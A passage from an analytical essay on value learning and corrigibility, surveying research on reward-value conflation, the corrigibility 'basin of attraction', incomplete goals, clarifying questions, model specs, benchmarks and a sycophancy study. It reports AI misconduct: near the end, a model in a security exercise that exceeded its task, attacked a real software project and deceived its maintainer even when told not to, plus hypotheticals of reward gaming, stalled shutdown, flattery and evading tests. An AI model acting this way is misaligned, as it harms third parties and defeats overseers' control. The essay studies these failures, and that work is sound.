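This confusion arises easily in a common way of training AI systems. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the system fits a reward function that explains their answers. This method normally assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it, but they also consider what is likely to happen after it ends.

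Suppose the woman sees two clips that both begin in an ordinary week. By the end of one, the agent has started on a bid, and in the other it is still idle. She prefers the first because a contract will follow, though nothing in the clip itself has benefited her. A system that explains her preference using only what happens in the clips will infer that preparing bids is good in itself.

Marklund and colleagues proved that if she judges clips in this way, and every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, the system learns V itself, apart from a constant. This is complete conflation (β = 1). It happens even if she is rational, and it doesn't go away with more data. They also proved that in their three-situation example, this leads to the worst possible result whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When openings come once in 100 weeks, any prize above about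 1.01 is enough.

With longer clips, the system recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too, but their theorems don't cover that case. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V.

Researchers used a reward function learned from people to train an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the theory well, though it is only one game. Hand-written rewards have caused similar trouble. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving closer to its goal learned to ride in circles indefinitely.

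Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to put off washing for a minute, then slowly lengthen the time. A system that learned from their transcripts might come to value the one-minute successes themselves. Since a cured patient stops coming, it would get the most of them by never moving patients past that step. Its developer would notice and fix this, but the system might then come to value some other intermediate step.

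Another of their hypothetical cases bears on corrigibility. If people want an agent to shut down, the steps towards shutting down are good as a means to that end. An agent that has learned to value the steps for their own sake has a reason to keep taking them and never finish.

### What this means for an agent that learns instrumental goals

Christiano's narrow agent is designed to learn instrumental goals. If its designers turned those goals into a reward function and had the agent maximise it over the long run, they would build in the confusion that Marklund and colleagues warn against. This rules out the most obvious way of carrying out the narrow approach, though other ways may still work.

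The agent could avoid the problem by keeping track of what each goal is for, as Wentworth and Lorell's chef does. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a version of this for preference learning. The system assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in, and it learns reward and value separately. It would then attribute the woman's preference for bidding to the contract that follows.

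The drawback is that the system has to learn r, which stands for what she wants for its own sake. In practice, it might be enough to learn some of the purposes behind her immediate aim. An agent that knows bids are for winning contracts knows that a bid has served its purpose once it is submitted. But contracts are themselves a means to an income, and the agent could pursue them as an end, for instance by taking on work that pays less than it costs. So it needs to know her purposes at least as far up as the highest goal it pursues without supervision.

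A designer can also reward intermediate steps without creating a trap by using a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. As with the commuter's platform bonus, the agent gets credit for starting a bid and loses that credit when it leaves that stage, so it gains nothing by staying. This works when the designer writes the bonuses, but a system that learns its rewards from people's choices won't make them cancel out unless somebody has designed it to.

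Van Roy also suggests that a system should keep learning as it acts, and ask before doing something risky that it may have misunderstood, as the genie should have asked King Midas whether he wanted even his food to turn to gold. That would prevent many disasters, but probably not this one, because an agent that spends another week improving a bid isn't doing anything that looks risky.

The trap also depends on how far ahead the agent plans, and two weeks is enough to fall into it. With a β of 0.05, preparing for one more week and then winning scores about 104, while winning now and then having an ordinary week scores about 100. The agent therefore puts the bid off for a week, and if it plans afresh every week, it never submits. An agent that considered only the next step would submit, because winning scores about 100 and carrying on about 4. Even under the complete conflation that preference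 learning can produce, winning would still score higher, by 99 to 97. When the learned reward is really her estimate of where each step leads, taking the best next step is right, and the error comes from adding up the estimates over time.

That is close to the agent Christiano described, which chooses each action by how good the person would judge that action to be. Marklund and colleagues' result is a strong argument for that design over one that maximises learned subgoals in the long run. But such an agent has no more foresight than the woman shows in judging each step, so if she overrates the value of another week on the bid, the agent will spend another week on it.

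## Whether mistakes about immediate aims can be corrected

If an agent spends another week on a bid because the woman overestimated the value of the extra week, she can correct that once she sees what she lost by it. The same goes for most mistakes about appointments and desserts. Defenders of narrow value learning hope that people will notice an agent's wrong guesses and that the agent will accept correction, so that its understanding of what they want keeps improving. If that happens, the agent's initial accuracy matters less than whether its errors shrink.

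### Why errors might shrink

In his 2017 essay on corrigibility, Christiano argued that such mistakes would be corrected, even in the hard case of AI systems that design their own successors. An agent normally prefers successors that share its own goals. If it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes the distortion on, and each generation may add another. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's goals. It may know those goals only roughly, but it knows that she would like the next version to understand them better.

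If each copyist of a map works from the previous copy and misplaces a town by a mile in a random direction, the town will typically be about three miles out after ten copies and ten miles out after a hundred. If each one instead measures the town's position again and makes a mistake of the same size, the town stays a mile out however many copies there are.

Christiano compared the first situation to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where someone who stumbles to one side ends up back on the path. He called the ravine a *basin of attraction*, a mathematical term for the starting points from which a system settles into the same end state. This meant he could worry less about slight errors and treat failures as separate events, such as an agent ceasing to accept correction. *0. CAST* relied on the same idea. Harms observed that corrigibility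 is almost the only useful goal that gives an agent no reason to protect that goal from change. A nearly corrigible AI should therefore help its developers make it fully corrigible.

Christiano was sure that some apparently small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and he wanted designers to build agents whose likely errors would leave them inside it. As with the off switch, he conceded that corrigibility learned in training might fail in unfamiliar situations.

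Yudkowsky feared that an AI might accept correction while it is less intelligent than people, then become more intelligent, reconsider the principle that led it to do so, and draw an extreme conclusion from it. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, so it would have no separate principle to reconsider.

### When the overseer is mistaken

Wei Dai accepted that a corrigible agent moves towards its overseer's preferences, but asked whether those preferences were a good target. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* treats the overseer and her agent as a single larger agent, which may itself have a distorted version of what she truly values. She may give too much weight to a fashionable ideology. She may take no interest in arguments against her moral beliefs and prefer advisers who agree with her, which makes her errors hard to correct. She may also not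 know which new experiences or changes to her own mind are safe.

Dai argued that the agent is safe only if people who start with distorted values tend to arrive at the right ones. But if human values have such a basin of attraction, an ambitious learner that starts out slightly wrong might also converge on them, and Christiano's argument would give no special reason to prefer corrigible agents. If there is no such basin, an agent can accept every correction and still end up serving the wrong values.

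Even if people can recover from their moral errors, ambitious learners may not be able to. People may recover because they keep arguing, living with the results and changing their minds. An AI that acts on its best guess without further guidance could end that process, even if the process would have corrected the errors.

One reader of Dai's essay similarly thought that distorted preferences are a disaster only if they become permanent, and that ambitious value learning is more likely to make its first guess permanent. The reply was that a corrigible agent could also make errors permanent if its overseer doesn't want to hear that she is wrong. With an ambitious learner, people could at least inspect what it had learned about how the overseer changes her mind, and might be alarmed enough to act.

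Another reader guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. People tend to notice errors in broad principles of reasoning because they can see which principles work in practice, so an AI that looked for values in roughly the way people do might remove mistakes faster than it added them. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, since he estimated, generously, that three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

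A third reader defended Christiano by arguing that every AI in a chain of successors refers back to the same overseer, and that it would be strange if all of them misread her in the same way. The reader allowed one exception, in which the AIs themselves gradually change what she wants.

That exception is serious, and Dai had raised it in 2018, in the discussion of Armstrong's story about the billionaire's will. He asked whether an agent should be corrigible to its user as she was at the start or as she is now. If it is corrigible to the original user, then once it has talked her into a false belief, nothing draws it back to what she used to think. If it is corrigible to the current user, the basin moves as she changes, and the agent can move it by influencing her. Christiano chose the current user, because otherwise there would be no basin, and granted that the agent could move it.

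How much this matters depends on the aim. If the woman says nine o'clock doesn't suit her, she is very unlikely to be wrong, and an agent that comes to agree with her has improved. If she says she doesn't want to hear objections to her plan to replace all her staff, an agent that learns to respect this becomes more accurate about her but less likely to help her see a mistake. Both are preferences about the present, so limiting the agent to immediate aims doesn't remove the problem, though it makes cases like the first much more common.

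### A ship tested on a lake

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objected to the idea of a basin itself. He thinks it is an abstract name for ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it fail, work out why and fix it. A corrigible AI doesn't interfere with this process. He argued that engineers will quickly fix every flaw they can detect and then have nothing to guide them, while the most important flaws remain.

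He compares the task to building a new type of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders will soon fix leaks and bad steering, but they also have to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which sailing on the lake can't show. They need a theory of how waves, salt and careless crews damage a ship, so that they can make each part strong enough in advance. The AI equivalent of the storm is a system that has run ten large research projects, made approved improvements to itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

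Gillen uses human examples to show how a flaw could stay hidden until then. People can have habits that please their parents and teachers, then drop them after careful thought. They can have a desire they never think about because it is out of reach. Someone may consult an imagined mentor, but only on matters where the mentor knows more. An agent that deferred to the woman in this way would pass every test while she knew her business better than it did, and would stop deferring once that was no longer true.

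Fixes in machine learning are also hard to trust. The easiest is to collect examples of the bad behaviour and train the system not to produce them. The behaviour then disappears from the tests, even if its cause remains. A cooperative AI can report what it notices about itself, but it knows no better than its makers how future changes will affect it.

Gillen considered two ways engineers could detect more problems. They could take the AI through the changes slowly and keep testing it, but an AI that clever may know when it is being tested. They could also read its written reasoning, but a flaw that it hasn't discovered yet won't appear there. He agreed that every problem they catch improves the odds, but considered this route "near guaranteed to fail". He saw one hopeful outcome, in which the engineers realise how little they can detect, pause, and develop systems whose beliefs and goals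 people can read directly.

Several readers looked for a middle stage in which an AI has begun to change but still wants to report it. One noted that people often lose their religion over years, with many doubts along the way. Gillen accepted that the comparison was decent. In it, the engineers are like a pastor trying to catch the doubts in time, and he agreed that this can sometimes work. But he expected an AI that can improve itself to drop a habit much faster than a person does.

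Another reader pointed out that shipbuilders do test for storms on land. They can soak bolts in warm seawater to produce ten years' worth of rust in about a month, then measure how much force the bolts withstand. This reply works for bolts because people know that rust weakens them and how to speed it up. It's much less clear how to reproduce the effects of ten years of thinking in a short test.

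Herd's instruction-following proposal had relied on something like the basin, but he told Gillen that he now saw little of one. He still hoped for real help from AI systems of roughly human ability that behave as intended, at least for now.

A longer dispute in the comments was about agents that treat corrections as evidence about what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game. Once such an agent has enough evidence, another correction hardly changes its mind. A reader argued that this does no harm, because an agent that was almost certain it understood the woman, and then saw her do something it had given a one-in-a-billion chance, should conclude that it had missed something and look for a new explanation. Gillen answered that this is corrigible behaviour produced by a mechanism that isn't corrigible, since the agent stops deferring when it considers the question settled. The reader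 was content with that, because by then the agent would understand people as well as they do. Gillen wanted correction to keep working even if the designers had made a mistake in the agent's goals.

### Two maps of the same minds

Harms, the other defender of the basin, had already changed his mind after talking to Gillen. In November 2025 he reported that his formula for power had failed and that there were two problems with the plan to improve an AI step by step.

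The basin picture measures the distance between minds by how much they differ in corrigibility. Engineers measure it by how much the software must change to turn one mind into the other. Harms saw no guarantee that the two measures agree. A small change to the software could make a large difference to corrigibility, and a small gain in corrigibility could require a large change to the software. Suppose that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, though some come close. The best network would then be almost perfectly corrigible, but to close the gap its makers would have to give up neural networks and build an almost entirely new kind of mind. Changes that large could easily take the AI out of the basin.

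One commenter didn't find this decisive, because small steps might be enough, and engineers could take care to get the AI back into the basin after a large one. The same commenter worried more about flattery. If a slightly flattering answer tends to earn a little more reward than a corrigible one, training pushes the AI a little further out of the basin each time, and that push may be stronger than any pull back in.

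The other problem is that the signs of trouble can disappear before the fault is fixed. Harms imagined an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic takes it apart and reassembles it, and the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. The mechanic can find out by driving the car, but testing a very powerful AI by running it could be catastrophic, so the engineers would need a good theory of minds to know what else to check. Without one, Harms expected them to build an AI that looks safer and safer but isn't safe.

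In the recorded discussion *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms and Gillen argued about whether to aim for corrigibility at all. Harms thinks focusing on corrigibility is the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control. Gillen doubts that aiming for it would make the first such systems behave any better.

Both criticisms concern flaws in an agent's willingness to accept correction. Gillen accepts that if designers got this willingness right at the start, they could improve everything else by trial and error. That would include the agent's picture of what the woman wants on Tuesday. So the basin argument is fairly strong for a deferential agent's mistakes about immediate aims, but weak as a reason to expect a not quite deferential agent to become fully deferential.

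### Leaving something off the list

Even an agent that accepts every correction can do damage between corrections. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much, using a model in which a person cares about L features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives an agent a goal that mentions only some of the features, and the agent pursues it as far as it can.

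Their main theorem uses two continuous functions that rise with every feature of a state s. U(s) is how good the state is to her, and C(s) is the resources it takes, where C(s) ≤ 0 means that the state is possible. The theorem is that the set of possible states with U(s) ≥ u is closed and bounded for every u if and only if every incomplete goal can be ruinous. That is, for any u, any continuous goal that rises with each feature it mentions, and any feature it omits, there is some level B such that if the omitted feature can fall below B, pursuing the goal brings her down to u or lower.

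Roughly, the set is bounded when any extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for her. This holds, for example, if U and C are both sums over the features, each extra unit of a feature uses at least some minimum of resources, and the value a feature adds per unit of resources falls towards zero as she gets more of it.

One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community, and values the site at the sum of the four. The goal the designer gives the system includes only the first two. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The table adds invented starting values and a rule that none of the four can fall below zero.

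| Situation | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system starts | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| It raises revenue and quality as far as possible | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| It does so without changing variety or well-being | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| The designer stops it at the best moment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The total can rise from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1, so the incomplete goal works well for a while. The final loss is modest only because variety and well-being can't go below zero. If they could fall without limit and the theorem's conditions held, the total could also fall without limit.

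The third row shows the limited-impact remedy. If the system can't affect what the goal leaves out, every gain in the goal is a real gain. In this example the system can do nothing, because the site has no spare resources and any improvement in the goal would reduce variety or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also warn that it is hard to make an agent leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down, which is the difficulty Armstrong illustrates with vases and air currents.

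The other remedy is to let the person change the goal, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee a good outcome. In the worst case, an agent destroys something valuable for a tiny gain before she can react, so her safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces what the goal omits only when this serves the goal. They also assume that U and C are smooth, with no increasing returns. If the goal then consists of the features that currently benefit her most per unit of resources, any small enough step that advances it makes her better off. She can repeat this with an updated goal until the most valuable features all matter equally. This requires that the agent not change the world too fast for her to react or make it harder for her to change the goal.

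Combining the remedies gives the best result. At each interval she tells the agent to trade the feature she values most at the margin against the one she values least, and to leave everything else alone. This provably converges to the best possible state. On the website, two instructions are enough. The first trades revenue against variety until both are at 5, and the second does the same for quality and well-being.

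This favours the narrow approach, because the agent never needs a complete account of what she values. It only needs to know what matters most to her now, which is close to an immediate aim. But someone has to know what that is, and the model assumes that she sees the whole state of the world and judges it correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left her possible irrationality for later work. A real designer gets revenue figures every hour but may learn about the community's well-being only after members have left.

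### How many surprises a corrected learner causes

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, counted the mistakes that correction can't avoid. They imagine an agent that does a series of tasks for the same person. The agent knows the goal of each task, such as getting coffee or driving to work, but has to learn the concerns the person brings to every task, such as her health, her finances and not breaking the law.

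In each task, the agent proposes a way of behaving. If it is worse for her than the best way by more than a tolerance ε, that counts as a mistake, and she shows the agent what she would have done. Her concerns are d numbers between −1 and 1, which never change. The agent knows how its actions affect the world, and she always recognises a mistake and demonstrates the best behaviour. Under these assumptions, some agent makes at most

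2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

mistakes (the logarithm is the natural one), however many tasks there are, and even if an opponent picks them to cause as many mistakes as possible.

The agent keeps a region that contains every set of concerns it still considers possible, and acts as if the set at the centre were the true one. When the person corrects it, it learns that the true set lies on one side of a line through the centre, discards the other side and draws a new region around what is left. Each mistake shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion. Sets of concerns very close to the true one always survive, so the region can't shrink below a certain size, and the mistakes have to stop.

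With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit depends on the number of concerns as follows.

| Number of concerns | Most mistakes the agent can make |
|---|---|
| 3 | 101 |
| 10 | 1,064 |
| 100 | 121,027 |

These are upper limits, and a cleverer method might do better. But Amin and colleagues proved that an opponent can force any method to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × log(1/ε). More concerns therefore mean more mistakes, so narrow tasks help the agent if only a few of her concerns bear on them.

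If she demonstrates only single runs of behaviour, which partly depend on chance, the limit grows to the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The agent needs far less help if it can choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues describe a set of artificial choices in which the agent learns from each demonstration whether each of her concerns is above or below a chosen number. Each demonstration halves the remaining range, so four are enough to estimate every concern to within 0.1.

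An agent can stop making mistakes without ever identifying a person's concerns. If she only drives to work and fetches coffee, it may never find out how she would weigh her health against her savings. That does no harm as long as nothing in her life raises the question. Amin and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that if no possible task could lead the agent into another mistake, its estimate of every concern must be within ε of the truth. So an agent needs full knowledge of someone's values only if it has to be right in every situation, which is how ambitious learning was defined.

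The assumptions leave out several problems. The contract that leaves the woman dependent on one supplier is a mistake precisely because she doesn't notice it for three years, yet Amin and colleagues think that poor behaviour a person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. Her concerns may also change, which would make some of the agent's earlier lessons wrong. The limit also applies to the number of mistakes regardless of their severity, so losing her house on the first task would count as one of the 1,064 allowed.

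### When a question is worth its price

An agent can avoid some mistakes by asking first, but questions also burden the woman. Suppose she writes "cancel the one o'clock" on a Thursday when her calendar has two entries for that hour, a sales call and "Anna". The agent is 80 per cent sure she means the sales call. Asking her would settle the matter, but the interruption would count as a loss of 5.

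If Anna is a neighbour who drops in most weeks, cancelling the wrong appointment costs 10. The average loss from acting on the guess is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent should cancel the sales call without asking. If Anna is her sister, and this is their first meeting in two years, the mistake costs 100 and the average loss is 20, so it should ask. In general, it should ask when

(1 − p) × M > c

where p is the chance that its guess is right, M is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of asking. Here the two options are equal when M is 25.

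The agent has the same request, the same calendar and the same 80 per cent in both cases. Only Anna's importance differs, and Anna has nothing to do with the woman's immediate aim. So the agent needs to know something about what the woman cares about beyond that aim, even though it never has to act on that knowledge except by asking.

The agent doesn't need to know much. If it can't tell which Anna this is, asking is better whenever there is more than a one-in-six chance that she is the sister. The woman could also tell it once to check before cancelling anything to do with her family, which would cover many cases.

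To calculate the value of better knowledge, suppose that one ambiguous request in twenty involves something as important as the sister. The user's average loss per request is 5 if the agent always asks, 2.9 if it never asks, and 2.15 if it can recognise the important cases and asks only then. The average improvement over never asking is small, but an agent that never asks cancels something precious about once in every hundred ambiguous requests.

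### How far reversibility can take the place of values

An agent could instead consider how hard a mistake would be to undo, which seems to depend on the world and not on the woman. If she notices that the agent has cancelled lunch with Anna, it can apologise and reinstate the lunch, for a total loss of 8, say. Acting at once is then better than asking, even in the sister's case, if the chance that the woman notices in time is above about 82 per cent. Being able to undo a mistake therefore protects her only to the extent that she checks what the agent has done.

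Armstrong's objection to low-impact agents applies here too, because whether a mistake has been undone depends on what the user cares about. The agent can put the lunch back in her calendar, but Anna has already read the message cancelling their first meeting in two years. Emptying the spam folder and deleting the only photograph of the user's father are equally permanent, but she would be annoyed if the agent stopped to ask about the spam. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, for example when a bank's offer expires at five o'clock. Reversibility does reduce what the agent needs to know, because the agent needs no view about the importance of the many actions that anyone would agree are easy to undo and that the user will certainly see.

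When there is time, the agent can also announce what it is about to do and wait, for example by writing that it will cancel the sales call at noon unless she objects. If we count reading the message as a loss of 1 and she misses one such message in ten, the average losses compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Anna is a neighbour | Anna is her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the sales call at once | 2 | 20 |
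| Asks and waits for an answer | 5 | 5 |
| Announces it and waits until noon | 1.2 | 3 |

The announcement is the best choice in both cases, so the agent doesn't have to know who Anna is. This holds as long as the woman reads at least four in five of its messages. She might do that if it sends three a day, but probably not if it sends forty, and the agent would then have to decide which ones to show her.

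## How well current AI systems work out what a user wants

An agent deciding whether to cancel the sales call, ask about it or announce its plan needs to know how likely its guess about what the user wants is to be right. The examples so far gave that probability, but a real assistant has to estimate it from a few typed words and whatever it knows about the person. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how they want their models to do this.

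### What the developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, lists three things Claude has to consider about a request. The first is the person's immediate desire, the result they want from this exchange, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too freely. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, whereas someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments in it. The second is the final goal behind the request. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, though it needn't fix them. The third is background standards that people rarely think to mention, such as using a project's existing programming language.

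Most of this is narrow value learning, which infers goals one or two steps above the request. But Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term wellbeing, and to accept their reliance on it when they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A shopkeeper who asks for a piece of code may have no wish to learn how to write it, while a student who types the same request might later regret not having learned. So to answer a routine question, Claude sometimes has to estimate what the user would want on reflection.

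Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and otherwise to act on the most plausible reading without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste hours, Claude should look for a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive step. This resembles the policy of announcing a cancellation and waiting until noon.

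OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version treated a misread request as a safety risk, such as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wanted the model to work out which of its actions were sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Moving the files into a folder is tolerable on almost any reading of that request, but deleting them is tolerable on only one or two. A model can often identify this difference without knowing which reading is right.

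OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. The Spec is now based on five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes another addition, on human oversight, under which models should stay correctable, disclose errors and risks, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

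The two companies' approaches used to look further apart. In a comment on *Claude's new constitution*, one reader reported that many acquaintances preferred OpenAI's strategy, which the reader described as making the models obey orders. These acquaintances feared that a model trained to have long-term goals could more easily decide that it had to subvert human control for the greater good. Herd's case for instruction-following has the same appeal. Anthropic addresses this fear by having Claude generally put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other values. OpenAI's new wording brings its approach closer to Anthropic's, because a model must know something about what people value to be faithful to intent in situations nobody foresaw. Both companies now want a model that knows a fair amount about people's values and still defers, much as Dai and Shah had imagined.

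The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answer. For narrow value learning, the difficult cases are those where someone's request conflicts with their interests. Both documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution.

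### Requests that leave things out

Researchers test how well models infer intent by giving them deliberately incomplete requests. *UserBench* (2025) does this with travel planning. A simulated traveller starts with a vague goal and reveals preferences gradually, often indirectly. The agent can use search tools and ask questions. To give an invented example, the traveller might mention a nine o'clock meeting on the day after the flight, and the agent would have to infer that a plane landing at three in the morning is unsuitable.

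*Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark's three measures as the overall quality of the result, whether the agent correctly identifies information that exists, and how well it draws out preferences before acting. The third comes closest to testing whether a model asks when it should, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by actively asking. On average, the models' answers matched everything the traveller wanted only 20 per cent of the time. The models used the search tools well, so their trouble lay mostly in finding out what to search for.

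The 20 per cent figure understates how well the models read people. An agent that gets each of five preferences right 72 per cent of the time will get all five right on only about 19 per cent of trips. Someone who books such a trip will usually find one or two things wrong with it, and can often have them changed. The figure for asking is harder to excuse, because asking a question would have taken the agent almost no effort. However, none of the three measures counts the burden on the traveller, so an agent could raise its score on the third by asking about everything, which is what annoys real users most.

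These scores are for models from mid-2025, and models have since improved a great deal at almost everything researchers measure. The test also has a limitation that better models won't remove. Its simulated traveller has a fixed list of preferences, knows them, and reveals them truthfully, so an agent succeeds by definition if it uncovers the whole list. The woman who wants cake at ten at night and fruit at nine in the morning has no such list, so a perfect score would show only that an agent can find out what a consistent person wants.

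Intent-Driven Situation Tracking describes two other tests that share this feature. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated customer over three to eight turns, using a company's software and following its rules. In VitaBench, the agent orders food, books restaurants and plans travel, sometimes within one task, while the user gradually reveals constraints on time and place. These tests can show whether an agent works out the details of a user's immediate aim, but not whether it would notice, after six months with the same customer, that the instrumental goals behind the orders had changed.

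### When people like what doesn't serve them

A system can understand a request perfectly and still fail to help the user by granting it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's own users, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It used a privacy-preserving method to search for three risks to users: forming a distorted picture of reality, making value judgements that were not really their own, and acting against their values.

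Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at about 1 in 1,300. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases, and about 300,000 conversations in which the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. About 40 per cent of the conversations were about software development, and these carried very little risk. The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. This is what we would expect from Christiano's argument about narrow domains, because in programming a person's immediate aim and deeper interests seldom conflict.

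In the personal conversations that went wrong, according to the study, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories of persecution, gave definite moral verdicts on people who weren't there to answer, and wrote complete personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Suppose the woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks for a message to send. An agent that writes a good one has read her immediate intent correctly. But if she would rather have worked out for herself what she felt, the agent has served one of her instrumental goals at the expense of another, and it could not have learned this from her request.

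Users more often approved of conversations with a greater potential for this kind of harm. This partly reversed where there were signs that the harm had happened. People who had apparently adopted Claude's verdicts or sent its messages tended to rate those conversations less favourably, but people who had apparently come to believe something false still rated theirs well. So some users noticed that they had said things they didn't mean, but those who had been misled didn't realise it and would not have corrected an agent that relied on them to do so.

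These judgements were based on transcripts, without knowledge of what later happened to the users, and harm seemed to have actually occurred less often than the risk of it. Only some users rate their conversations, and they may be unusual. Still, the result resembles the evidence from social media feeds, where a signal that worked tolerably on average failed for a particular type of content. Such a failure matters more here because developers can train assistants on approval. A model that learned only from these ratings would learn to agree with people who feel persecuted, and it could also become better at predicting what its users wanted to hear.

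### Knowing what people value

Models may understand people even though assistants often fail to ask clarifying questions and people often approve of answers that harm them. In his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that models understand people well enough to settle an old dispute over what he called the value identification problem. The problem is to specify a function that gives the value of any outcome, so that someone could in principle attach it to a powerful optimiser and get good results. Yudkowsky and others had expected this to be hard, mainly because human values are complex.

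Barnett distinguished between getting an AI to understand human values, getting it to care about them, and obtaining a function that can tell good outcomes from bad. Understanding alone would not provide that function, because the AI might lie about human values or stay silent when asked. He claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as people could, and that its answers generally approximated human judgement. If so, a rough version of the function already existed, and it had taken much less effort than the early writers expected. He was unsure how difficult it would be to make an AI care about human values.

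The first reply was that the early writers had always assumed a superintelligence would understand people, but doubted that it would act on what it understood. Barnett agreed, but argued that they had also treated specifying values as a separate, serious problem, and that this problem now looked easier.

Other critics thought Barnett's test was too easy. They accepted that GPT-4 knows to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but thought the hard part was finding a concept that stays good when a powerful system pursues it. A weak system that aims to make people smile will tell jokes, but the same aim becomes dangerous in a system strong enough to produce smiles by other means. Another participant thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people answer when asked, while his opponents meant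 something closer to what humanity would want after an idealised process of reflection. In the terms used here, GPT-4 had shown that it knew preferences-as-elicited, and his critics were asking about preferences-on-reflection.

Both objections are much weaker when the aim is narrow, because an agent that uses its knowledge to interpret a request doesn't push that knowledge to extremes. To decide whether to check before cancelling lunch with Anna, it needs to know that people mind missing a sister they haven't seen for two years, but it doesn't need a definition of sisterly love that would still be right if an agent maximised it. What people say when asked is usually good enough for this, so Barnett's argument supports a narrow learner much better than it supports the ambitious project he was discussing.

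The first reply applies to both narrow and ambitious learners. A model can know that she would mind if it cancelled the lunch, and cancel it anyway. In 2023 this was mostly a theoretical worry, but two investigations published in 2026 examined it directly.

### The same model, asked and left to work

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models internet access and a computer-security exercise in which they had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived its maintainer. UK AISI's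 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real harm.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. That could have been an honest mistake, so *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue the task from each edited version in a simulation with no internet connection, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

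After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

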